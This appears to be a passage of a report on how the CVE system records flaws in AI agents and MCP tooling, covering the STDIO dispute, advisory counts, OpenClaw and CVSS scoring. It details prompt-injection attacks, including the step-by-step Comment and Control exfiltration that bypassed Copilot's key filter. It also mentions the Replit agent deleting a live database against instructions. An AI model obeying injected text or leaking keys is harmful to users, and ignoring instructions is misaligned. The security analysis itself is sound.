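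The CNA could not record the agent's decision. Suppose Replit had already separated the databases and Lemkin had deliberately given the agent access to the live one. The agent could still have ignored the instruction, but it would not have broken any boundary that the product enforced. That would be a reliability failure, and it might appear in one run out of a thousand. A CVE record has no natural place for that probability, which is probably what a user would most want to know.

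### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

The largest argument about intended behaviour concerns STDIO, MCP's usual method of connecting to a local server. STDIO stands for standard input and output, the channels through which a program receives and returns text. Before connecting, the host starts the server by reading a command from a configuration entry and passing it to the operating system. A normal command might run `python` with the file `myapp.py`.

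MCP's software development kits (SDKs) run the command they are given without checking that it starts an MCP server. If the command deletes files instead, the SDK reports a failed connection only after the files are gone. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but dangerous if an application copies it from a web form that strangers can fill in.

OX Security's researchers began investigating this in November 2025 and published on 15 April 2026, after more than 30 private disclosures. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The researchers found several ways to reach it:

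- Some applications, such as the gateway LiteLLM, let users type a command into a settings page or submit one as configuration.
- The workflow builder Flowise allowed only certain programs, including `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. The researchers got past this by giving `npx` an option that makes it run any command.
- The agent platform Letta AI offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its server still accepted STDIO if someone altered the request on its way there.
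- Windsurf could be led by prompt injection to add a malicious entry itself.

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. It suggested that developers set a list of permitted commands in advance, or turn on an option, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, before running commands not on the list. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX also wanted sandboxing at the protocol level and common security standards for MCP marketplaces. The researchers had submitted a harmless test package to 11 of these, and nine accepted it.

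Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to OX, the company considered STDIO a secure default and held developers responsible for checking input. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". Nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO, but the researchers said this fixed nothing.

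Anthropic's position is defensible because STDIO exists to start programs on the user's own machine, and anyone who can edit the configuration can already choose which programs to start. The Model Context Protocol security policy applies similar reasoning to malicious servers, which can already run code because the user has started them. The policy still covers injection bugs in the official SDKs and attacks over a remote connection.

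Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company, takes this argument further in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026). Hirschberg accepts that the applications had real bugs but objects to blaming the protocol, because developers' machines are full of files whose contents become commands. Jupyter, a tool for interactive programming, has started programs from a very similar configuration file for about a decade. Git runs scripts from a folder called hooks, and nobody calls that a flaw. The flaw in CVE-2024-32002 was that a malicious project could write its own script into that folder while a user was copying the project.

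Hirschberg's distinction fits the CVE rules on shared specifications, which depend on whether a secure option exists. OX's own example of intended use is secure because the command is written into the program. The rules therefore favour separate numbers for LiteLLM, Flowise and the rest, which is what they received. OX could seek a number for MCP itself by arguing that the SDKs have an insecure default, but this is hard to argue because they have no default command.

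This does not settle whether the design is good. Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argues that when so many independent teams make the same mistake, the developers are not the only ones responsible. OX's findings support that argument, but they do not include a failure rate because nobody counted the applications that handle STDIO safely. SecurityWeek does note that GitHub's installation withstood the tests.

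OX's results also weaken the case for one of its remedies, a list of permitted programs inside the SDKs. Flowise already had such a list, and the researchers bypassed it with a single option. A list in the SDKs would fail in the same way unless it fixed the whole command, which would stop users from adding their own servers. The `allow_unsafe_command_execution` option looks more promising. It wouldn't protect a careless developer who turned it on, but it would warn every developer when the risk arises. It would also break existing programs until someone updated them.

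Other makers besides Anthropic also rejected reports. OX's partial list of rejected reports has 13 entries, including projects from LangChain, Amazon and NVIDIA. Some makers replied that their product is meant to let users run code. Others said that their code only carries messages and that the developers who use it are responsible. A few pointed out that the commands run in a sandbox. OX concedes that a sandbox protects other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the free computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

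MCP's ownership complicates the question of whose view should count. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, four months before OX published. Reporters and researchers still looked to Anthropic for the answer.

### How many CVEs, and how many servers?

Published counts of the resulting CVEs differ. OX's April announcement advertised ten CVEs and listed ten products, but it gave Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, so it contains only nine distinct CVEs. The advisory gives Jaaz its own identifier and adds Flowise and LangBot, for a total of twelve. It also describes five products without CVEs: LangFlow, Letta AI and three that OX does not name. VentureBeat, however, includes LangFlow and Letta AI among the products with CVEs.

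The advisory then lists five related CVEs that other researchers had reported, for a total of 17, none of which covers the SDKs' basic behaviour. One of the five, CVE-2025-49596, affected MCP Inspector, a testing tool from the MCP project itself. The project was evidently willing to treat running commands as a flaw when outsiders could trigger it.

OX's April list marks three products as patched, one as having added a warning, and the other six only as "reported". SecurityWeek therefore overstated the fixes when it reported that makers had patched more than ten serious flaws.

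The figures for exposure vary far more, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX ran a command |
| 915 | LangFlow installations reachable from the internet |
| More than 7,000 | Servers at public addresses with STDIO active |
| Up to 200,000 | OX's estimate of all vulnerable installations |
| More than 150 million | Downloads of the affected software |

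Only the six platforms are confirmed cases. The 7,000 servers are candidates, because a server can have STDIO active without letting a stranger choose the command. VentureBeat explains that OX extrapolated the 200,000 figure from those 7,000, but later in the same article treats it as the number of servers OX had documented. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* also presents the estimate as "200K+ exposed servers", and it gives 150 million downloads in its title but 50 million in its text.

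The count of 915 publicly visible LangFlow installations is the most useful of the larger figures. LangFlow was designed for local use, so its developers might argue that putting it on the internet is the user's mistake. Pilot guidance from the CVE Program would partly support that argument, since it advises against assigning a CVE number when untrusted input can reach a flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. But with 915 installations publicly visible, it would be hard to call this kind of use unrealistic.

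### Recording what CVE omits

Several projects try to record AI failures that fall outside the CVE list. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest to CVE in form. It gives AI failures their own identifiers and sorts them into a taxonomy that extends beyond security. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, argues that without such identifiers, flaws take longer to fix once discovered. That is plausible, but an identifier speeds up repairs only if makers and scanning tools use it, and most of them rely on CVE.

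*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on how flaws are reported rather than how they are numbered. It proposes a standard form for flaws in general-purpose AI systems, on which a researcher would describe the behaviour, the policy it violates and the system version. The form would cover safety and other harmful effects as well as security. The paper also recommends that AI companies accept such reports from outsiders and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that a shared centre pass reports on to every company affected. A shared centre suits prompt injection because an attack that works on one model often works on others.

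This scheme could handle the Replit case even if the databases had been separate, because ignoring a clear instruction is reportable whether or not it breaks a security boundary. However, such behaviour can be hard to reproduce. A maintainer can usually reproduce a command injection flaw on demand, but a model may misbehave only occasionally, and its provider may change it before anyone investigates.

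The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and groups those about the same event under one number. An entry doesn't have to identify a faulty line of code, an affected version or an agreed cause, so the database can include both the Replit deletion and a theft of data through a malicious package. Because it relies heavily on news coverage, it is more likely to include striking failures with well-known victims than routine failures inside companies, so its totals are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm.

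The main argument against adding more systems is that security teams already struggle to match the identifiers they have. One flaw can have a CVE number and a GHSA number, and a third or fourth number would create more duplicates and more chances to miss a warning. The CVE list has also expanded before, to include cloud services. The current rules allow further expansion, because CNAs may recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, and the programme must consider new guidance once people broadly agree on how to treat a doubtful type of case. Labelling records can also make a single list more useful without adding new identifiers. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a group of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into attacks on AI itself, flaws in AI's supply chain, and flaws unrelated to AI.

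Agreement has been slow, though. The CVE Program's AI working group has existed since August 2024, and its tasks include drafting a playbook on when prompt injection and similar problems should get CVE numbers. When the group asked members which cases they would number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to CVE Program minutes. A public forum in July 2026 discussed changes to CVE processes but reached no clear consensus on how far broader changes should go (CVE Program, 2026).

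At that forum the security researcher Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a naming system, which suggests a sensible limit to how far CVE should be stretched. A flaw in Asana's server or Windsurf's approval process is a lasting weakness in a named product, and a second identifier for it would add little. The deletion of Lemkin's database was an event, so a record of it needs a date, a victim and an account of what the agent did. That record can link to a CVE record if investigators later find a flaw behind the deletion.

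## Eligible flaws that never get a number

A flaw can meet the CVE definition and still have no CVE number. The maintainer may fix it in a routine release without telling anyone, or may publish an advisory without requesting a number. A company may pay the person who found it and tell its customers nothing. Other cases stall because a maintainer never replies, a CNA refuses the request or takes weeks to handle it, or the reporter gives up. Users bear most of the harm but have almost no influence over these decisions, because they usually don't know the flaw exists.

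### Who wants a number

Maintainers have more influence than anyone else over whether a flaw gets a CVE number, but they often benefit least from it. They can publish a GitHub advisory on their own but may wait weeks for a number, as rclone's maintainer did. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, says that many projects now publish an advisory without a number and request one later or not at all.

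CVE numbers can also make a project look bad, because people compare products by counting them. A project that reports every flaw can seem less safe than one that fixes its flaws quietly. Jerry Gamblin ran into a similar problem with a public tracker of advisories for the AI agent OpenClaw. Other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake the count for the number of unpatched flaws, and Gamblin added the fixed versions. A maintainer who expects readers to make that mistake has a reason not to request a CVE number, or even publish an advisory.

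The risk of tipping off attackers before users have updated is a decent reason to delay announcing a fix for a few days. Maintainers can also use it to defend a silent fix, but it is a poor reason never to announce one, especially in open-source projects, where attackers can read the fix in the public code while users have no particular reason to install it.

Some reports never lead to a fix. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings. curl had suspended its paid bounties in January for similar reasons, and the software company Nextcloud paused its own programme in April. A maintainer who has just read twenty invented flaws may not open the next report, even if it is real.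 Reports to curl are now mostly accurate, but a large number of accurate reports can keep a reporter waiting just as long.

The paperwork is a small burden for large companies, but publishing an advisory reveals to customers and attackers a weakness that the company may not know how to remove completely, as is often the case with prompt injection. The company can instead thank the finder privately with a bounty.

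The finder may not mind if a flaw gets no CVE number, because bounty programmes can pay without one. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. A CVE number is a useful public credential, particularly for somebody new to the field, but a researcher who lives on bounties can probably earn more by looking for another flaw than by arguing for a number.

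CNAs also have reasons both for and against assigning a number. For each request, they must check a technical claim, write a record and perhaps defend it in a dispute. Security companies may do this work for other people's products because their customers want the data, but this favours popular software. A CNA is unlikely to volunteer for an MCP server with fifty users and an absent maintainer.

### Three bounties and no advisory

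On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. All three companies had already paid for reports of it. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as when a stranger proposes a change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). The agent reads the stranger's text in a job that also holds the repository owner's access keys, so an instruction injected into that text can make the agent publish the keys on GitHub.

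Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests. It copied the title of a pull request straight into Claude's prompt, didn't limit which tools Claude could use, and passed all the job's keys to the program that ran Claude. Guan wrote a title telling Claude to list the running processes and their settings. Claude did this and reported the keys as a security finding, which the tool posted as a comment.

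Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test other agents. To test Google's agent, Gemini CLI Action, they added a fake section of trusted content to an issue, and Gemini posted its own key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to attack. GitHub removed sensitive keys from the shell that Copilot used, scanned outgoing changes for keys, and blocked most network connections. Guan got past all three defences:

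1. The attacker hides instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue. GitHub doesn't display such comments, so a developer sees only a harmless request and assigns the issue to Copilot.
2. Copilot lists the running processes. The shell itself has no keys, but it can read the settings of other processes that still do.
3. Copilot converts the list to base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain characters. The scanner looks for the usual beginnings of GitHub keys and no longer finds them.
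4. Copilot uploads the file to GitHub as part of a pull request. The firewall allows this because uploading code to GitHub is Copilot's job.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings.

| Agent | Bounty | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, blocked the `ps` command that lists processes, and added security advice to the documentation |
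| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions |

Neither Anthropic, Google nor GitHub (which Microsoft owns) had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number when The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* appeared in April 2026. Anthropic had received its report in October 2025 and paid a bounty in November. Its users learned of the problem from Guan about five months after the payment.

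It is debatable whether all three flaws deserved numbers. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and a maker's documented limits count under the CVE rules. But that reply is hard to reconcile with a critical rating and a change to the code. Someone who installs a security reviewer would also reasonably expect that a stranger can't use a title to make it publish their keys.

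The Copilot flaw has the strongest case for a number. GitHub had written a filter to keep keys away from the shell, but it left open a route that engineers could close. GitHub called the exposure a known consequence of its design. That may explain why GitHub saw nothing new in the report, but its customers did not necessarily know about the exposure. The Gemini flaw has a weaker case because it looks more like a new phrasing that got past the model's instructions.

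Fewer projects were at risk than a reader might assume from the product names. GitHub Actions normally withholds keys from pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, although some owners change this setting. The Copilot attack also worked only if a developer assigned the malicious issue.

The lack of an advisory still mattered for exposed projects, because many projects keep their automated jobs on a set version of each tool and would have kept running the old one. Updating was also only a partial remedy. Guan points out that blocking `ps` leaves another command that reads the same settings from the system's files. An advisory could have told users that it was safer to allow the agent only the tools it needed.

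Guan's persistence also affected the outcome. GitHub first told Guan that it could not reproduce the Copilot problem. It reopened the report only after Guan sent parts of Copilot's code, recovered from the published program, that showed the filter and the list of keys it was supposed to remove. Many reporters would not have had the skill or patience to do this, and their reports would have stayed closed.

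### How many advisories have no CVE

Nobody can count the flaws that a company fixes silently, but advisories without a CVE number are public. Costa counted them for the security company Safety in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*. The sample was every GitHub-reviewed advisory published between January and June 2026 for packages on PyPI, except withdrawn advisories.

| Packages | Advisories | Without a CVE | Share |
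|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 347 | 69 | 20% |
| Everything else | 1,005 | 98 | 10% |
| Total | 1,352 | 167 | 12% |

Safety sells a vulnerability database that competes with the public ones, and its coverage of flaws without CVE numbers is a selling point. That is a reason to treat its count with care, though the underlying advisories are public and anyone can repeat the count. The AI group also includes software other than agent tools, such as vLLM, which runs language models, and MLflow, which developers use to manage machine-learning projects.

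The overall figure of 12% seems fairly reliable for this sample. The twofold gap between AI tools and the rest is less reliable, partly because AI tools made up a growing share of the advisories over the six months. Their advisories were therefore newer on average and had had less time to receive a number. Some may have received one later through backfill, in which a CNA numbers flaws that are already public.

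The AI figure also depends heavily on a few projects. PraisonAI, an agent framework, accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, and 38 of those appeared on a single day, 18 June. If none of those 38 had a CVE number when Safety made its count, excluding them would reduce the share of AI advisories without one to 31 out of 309, or 10%, the same as for everything else. This case is hypothetical, but it shows how one maintainer's habits or one slow batch of requests could produce the whole difference.

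The sample includes only reviewed advisories, which is its biggest limitation for estimating how many eligible flaws lack a number. It leaves out flaws that had no advisory, such as the one in Claude Code Security Review and those that were fixed silently. The true share of eligible flaws without a number could therefore be well above 12%, even if some of the 167 advisories received numbers later.

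A higher but much less reliable estimate comes from *No-CVE advisories*, an online list that includes OpenClaw and PraisonAI, where 150 of 297 advisories have no number. The list doesn't explain how the 297 were chosen. It also presents all 150 as confirmed vulnerabilities, although according to its own note on one OpenClaw entry, no direct security flaw was found in the code.

A flaw can lack a number even after the maintainer has fixed it and published the details. Costa found a fixed version listed for all 120 of PraisonAI's advisories and all 78 affecting Open WebUI, another AI project. Some of these advisories still lacked the identifier that other companies' tools search for.

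### How OpenClaw's flaws got their numbers

OpenClaw is an npm package, so none of its advisories are in Safety's sample. It is an open-source agent that runs on users' own computers and can access the shell, files, browser and messaging apps. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became very popular in early 2026. Researchers rushed to examine it, and the project published more than 200 GitHub advisories in about three weeks.

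Most of these had no CVE number. VulnCheck, which keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, is also a CNA and offered to assign numbers to 170 of them. According to Gooding, it contacted two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One did not reply, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

VulnCheck then called "dibs" on the whole list. A CNA calls dibs to tell the others informally that it intends to examine a flaw and perhaps number it. MITRE objected that the signal was for individual vulnerabilities, not every advisory from a popular supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the request was closed.

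Josh Bressers, vice-president of security at the software company Anchore, thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody had volunteered to do the work. MITRE had a point, because 170 advisories are not necessarily 170 vulnerabilities under the counting rules, but its objection did not help users whose tools could not detect the flaws.

VulnCheck numbered many of these flaws anyway. It reserved one identifier on 27 February and published the record on 5 March, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The table in Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) lists 46 OpenClaw records published that day, compared with 35 in all of February. By 11 March the table had 81 records in total, while OpenClaw's page listed 255 advisories, so at most about a third of the advisories had a published CVE record.

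The numbers VulnCheck assigned tended to appear weeks after the flaws became public. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) records that a flaw in how OpenClaw unpacked archive files was public on 15 February, and its CVE record appeared 18 days later. The delays for two later flaws are known less exactly, but the dates of CISA's assessments set a rough limit. CISA assessed the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* 29 days after it became public, and the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-53810* (2026) after 15 days.

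Because of these delays, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had to issue warnings before it had all the CVE numbers. CIRCL (2026) keeps a copy of one about OpenClaw, issued on 6 April. The office added CVE numbers to it two weeks later and revised them three days after that. For another warning, issued on 30 March, it added some numbers the next day and others only after three weeks. A German company that waited for a CVE number before acting would have lost much of the benefit of the early warning.

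Hundreds of OpenClaw flaws did eventually get CVE numbers. A small agency's blog, anim.hr, gives a secondhand count of 238 by spring 2026. NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker*, which matches vulnerability records to the packages in a Linux distribution, later showed 503 matches for OpenClaw, some of which may be wrong. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May. These counts come from different dates and methods, so subtracting one from another would not give the number of flaws still without a CVE.

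VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon gave "client interest" as a reason for the effort. OpenClaw's maintainers did not want the numbers, but the agent was so popular that a company had a commercial reason to assign them, which makes OpenClaw a poor guide to what happens to obscure tools. The same blog lists no CVEs for four agent development kits from Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those kits may be better written than OpenClaw, fewer people may have examined them, or their makers may have fixed flaws without requesting numbers. The CVE list alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

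Numbering by an outsider can also lead to duplicate advisories. GitLab's *GHSA-wwwc-f646-vj2j* (2026) shows a second GitHub advisory for an OpenClaw flaw that already had one. The duplicate cites VulnCheck's notice and CVE number, so GitHub probably created it when it imported VulnCheck's record. Until GitHub withdrew it several days later, a simple count of advisories would have included the flaw twice.

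### What a CVE-only scanner misses

A vulnerability scanner lists the packages on a system, with their versions, and compares the list with a database of known flaws. If the database contains only CVE records, the scanner won't report a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. In Safety's sample, such a scanner would miss one in eight advisories, and one in five for AI tools.

Flaws without a CVE number can be serious. When a user set up a remote connection, some versions of OpenClaw accepted the address of a gateway found on the network without asking whether the user trusted it. An attacker's gateway could then collect the user's credentials. The entry for this flaw in another advisory database, GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), has no CVE number among its references. Kodem's *openclaw vulnerabilities* lists several more flaws by GitHub identifier alone and rates them high severity. One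 let certain PowerShell commands bypass OpenClaw's list of permitted commands.

Users who always install the latest version get these fixes even without a warning. The lack of a CVE number matters most in organisations that run older versions and update only when a tool alerts them. Patch-management and compliance systems often depend on CVE numbers too, and Bressers says many groups ignore any flaw without one.

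Studies that draw only on the CVE list also miss flaws that never got a CVE number. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the list for MCP flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026 and ended up with 24. Its dataset could not include an MCP flaw that had only a GitHub advisory. Zhang and colleagues started from GitHub's advisories instead and collected 446 flaws in OpenClaw's source code alone. The two studies cover different software and periods, but someone who knew only the first would think researchers had found far fewer flaws in agent tooling than they had.

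Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads CIRCL's security research team, asks why a flaw needs a CVE number if it already has a documented GitHub advisory. A scanner that reads both kinds of identifier has little need for the CVE number, but Dependabot alerts still have to wait for GitHub's review. An earlier study by Segal's group, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026), covered 288,604 advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, or about 8%. This low share overstates the problem because the unreviewed advisories include CVE records that GitHub imported in bulk, many of them for software outside the package collections GitHub supports.

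Even GitHub's advisories leave out flaws that people discuss only in a project's public issues. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 358 OpenClaw issues with a security label and kept 180 as concrete security reports, 137 of them already closed. Some of these probably have advisories too, but a scanner would miss any that developers fixed without one, whichever identifiers it reads. The flaw in Claude Code Security Review in April 2026 was also invisible to scanners, so a project running an old version would have had to learn about it from Guan's post or the news.

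## Severity scores and the reliability of CVE records

A CVE number puts a flaw on the lists that scanners read, but an organisation with thousands of unpatched flaws still has to decide which to fix first. Many start with the severity score, and some automatically open an urgent ticket for anything rated critical. Relying on the score works only if the flaw is real and somebody has scored it sensibly. Flaws in agent tools are hard to score, fewer records now get a second assessment, and in July 2026 a batch of invented flaws reached the CVE list with some of the highest possible scores.

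### How mcp-remote's flaw scores 9.6

CVE-2025-6514, the command injection flaw in mcp-remote, has a CVSS version 3.1 score. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns CVSS. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines eight base metrics. An analyst picks a value for each metric, and most values correspond to a constant in a formula.

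JFrog published its choices as a vector, a line of abbreviations such as `UI:R`, which means that user interaction is required. The table spells out the vector from the full record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) reproduces.

| Metric | Value | What it means for mcp-remote | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attacker can expect it to work every time | 0.77 |
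| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account on the machine | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required | The user has to connect to the attacker's server | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The damage spreads beyond mcp-remote itself | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | The attacker can read the user's data | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High | The attacker can change it | 0.56 |
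| Availability (A) | High | The attacker can stop the system from working | 0.56 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148.
2. Convert it to an impact figure. For changed scope this is 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048.
3. Multiply the constants for ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835.
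4. Add the two figures and, for changed scope, multiply by 1.08. The result is 9.594, which rounds up to 9.6. Any result above 10 counts as 10.

FIRST calls scores of 9.0 and above critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 4.0 to 6.9 medium.

Changing one choice can move the flaw into another band. If the scope is unchanged, the impact figure is 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 and the factor of 1.08 no longer applies, so the score falls to 8.8, in the high band. If the scope is changed but no user interaction is needed, 0.85 replaces 0.62 in step 3 and the total exceeds the limit, so the score is capped at 10.0.

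The choice of scope is debatable. Scope changes when the damage reaches something under a different security authority, which is a mechanism that controls access, such as an operating system or a sandbox. JFrog presumably counted the user's operating system as separate from mcp-remote. But mcp-remote runs as a program under the user's account, so an analyst could argue that the operating system already controlled its access and the scope did not change. The same attack would then not be rated critical.

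A single score also doesn't show differences between users. JFrog demonstrated full control of shell commands on Windows, but on macOS and Linux it could only run programs with limited control over their arguments. The base score reflects the reasonable worst case, so it is 9.6 for macOS and Linux too. JFrog also describes an attacker on the local network who hijacks an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server. FIRST treats that kind of interception as high complexity. If it were the only way to attack mcp-remote, the score would be 7.9.

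Scores are less precise than their decimal place suggests. FIRST's working group assigned severity bands to combinations of metric values, using real vulnerabilities as a guide, and then adjusted the formula until its results roughly matched. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination it considered high can score from 6.6 to 9.3. The scope metric changes mcp-remote's score by 0.8 points, which is more than that margin, but the user interaction metric changes it by 0.4, which is within it.

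### Why agents are hard to score

In the README attack, a coding agent reads a planted line while setting up a project and then runs the attacker's program. An analyst scoring this attack has to decide whether it involves user interaction.

FIRST's test is whether a person other than the attacker, or a process that such a person started, has to take part. A model is not a person, so its reading of the poisoned page does not count by itself. But the developer asked the agent to set up the project, which looks like a user-started process, so "required" seems the better value. For an agent that automatically reviews every incoming pull request, the value should be "none" because no other person has to take part. In Guan's Comment and Control attack, the value would be "none" for Claude Code Security Review, which ran automatically, and "required" for Copilot Agent, which needed a developer to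 assign it the issue.

Approval requests also complicate scoring. If the agent asks before running a command, the user's click clearly counts as user interaction. If the attack works only when the user has switched the requests off, FIRST's rule is to score the product with them off, however few people use that setting. If the setting is well documented, the same case could be ineligible for a CVE number and still score close to 10.

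Attack complexity is hard to score because models are unpredictable. The value is "low" if the attacker can expect repeatable success and "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injected instruction that a model obeys once in twenty runs seems to fit "high", which would lower a score like mcp-remote's from 9.6 to 8.3. But an attacker can plant the same instruction in hundreds of projects with little effort, so a success rate of one in twenty is enough. CVSS has no metric for success rate. The rate may also change whenever the provider updates the model, whereas base metrics are supposed to stay constant over time.

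The hardest choice is how much harm to assume. FIRST tells analysts to count only the access that the attacker gains and to settle on a reasonable final outcome. An attacker who takes over an agent gains whatever access its user has given it, which might be permission to read one folder or to run shell commands with the keys to a company's live database. The table shows the CVSS 3.1 scores for one planted line under different assumptions, with network access, low attack complexity and no required privileges throughout.

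| What the hijacked agent can do | Scope | Score if interaction is required | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files and send them out | Unchanged | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Read private files and send them out | Changed | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Run any command | Unchanged | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Run any command | Changed | 9.6 | 10.0 |

An analyst could defend any of these numbers for some installation of the same product, and they range from medium to the maximum.

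CVSS lets each organisation replace the published values with its own. A company that runs mcp-remote under a tightly restricted account might reduce all three kinds of harm to "low" and get a score of 7.1. To do this for agents, however, it would have to know what every agent can reach, which changes each time somebody connects another MCP server. Most published scores are base scores, which leave out such adjustments. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", but an automatic rule for critical tickets uses the score as one.

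### What CVSS 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 removes the scope metric. According to a post republished on the security site Vulners, analysts had found it unclear and vendors were scoring it inconsistently. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to "subsequent systems", which are any others the attack affects. This suits agents well, because hijacking an assistant may do little harm to the assistant itself but expose the databases and accounts connected to it.

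User interaction now has two levels, active and passive. Finite State, a security company that reviewed a preview of the new version, describes active interaction as deliberately doing something with the attacker's material, such as enabling macros in a document. Passive interaction is ordinary activity that the user could not have recognised as dangerous. Asking an agent to set up a poisoned project would be passive interaction, while approving the attacker's command would be active. If the approval screen doesn't show the command, as in some of OX Security's attacks, "passive" seems fairer.

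A new metric, attack requirements, records whether an attack depends on particular conditions in how the system is deployed or run. It might be a natural place to record that a model obeys an injected instruction only sometimes, but it can't show how often, because its only values are "none" and "present". An attack that works nine times in ten would get the same value as one that works once in a hundred.

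FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also introduces labels that show what a score includes. CVSS-B is a base score alone, while CVSS-BTE also accounts for current threats and the user's own environment. Readers can see whether anyone has assessed these additional factors, though the labels don't require scorers to do so.

Older records don't gain these details automatically. JFrog supplied only a CVSS 3.1 score for mcp-remote. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-6514 mcp-remote* (2025) adds a 4.0 vector with passive user interaction and high impact on both the vulnerable and the subsequent systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still lists the 4.0 severity as pending.

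### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security risks, has proposed a scoring system specifically for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for the technical flaw. The analyst then rates the system on ten factors that could make a flaw in an agent more damaging, and combines the ratings into an agentic risk score. OWASP treats these factors as a "force multiplier" on the original flaw. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor.

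The proposal covers failures that CVSS handles badly or not at all. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent with broad permissions misreads an instruction to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory. Something similar happened to Jason Lemkin's database on Replit.

AIVSS does arithmetic on numbers that are ranks. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool built around OWASP's factors, points out that going from 2.0 to 5.0 on the CVSS scale is not the same increase in severity as going from 4.0 to 7.0. It sorts systems into groups instead of multiplying their scores. OWASP's document includes a caveat about the same problem but still presents its equation.

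*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an anonymous review, reports that the AIVSS weights are still being formally validated and that nobody has specified how AIVSS scores should relate to CVE or NVD records. AIVSS also requires a CVSS 4.0 score, which many existing records, including the official one for mcp-remote, lack.

OWASP also uses AIVSS to score ten broad risks, such as "agent untraceability", and acknowledges that they overlap. Scoring a broad risk may help a company plan, but no single patch can fix the whole category. OWASP mentions the decision whether to keep an agent, limit its features or stop using it, and AIVSS looks more useful for that than for ranking CVE records.

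### Who supplies a score

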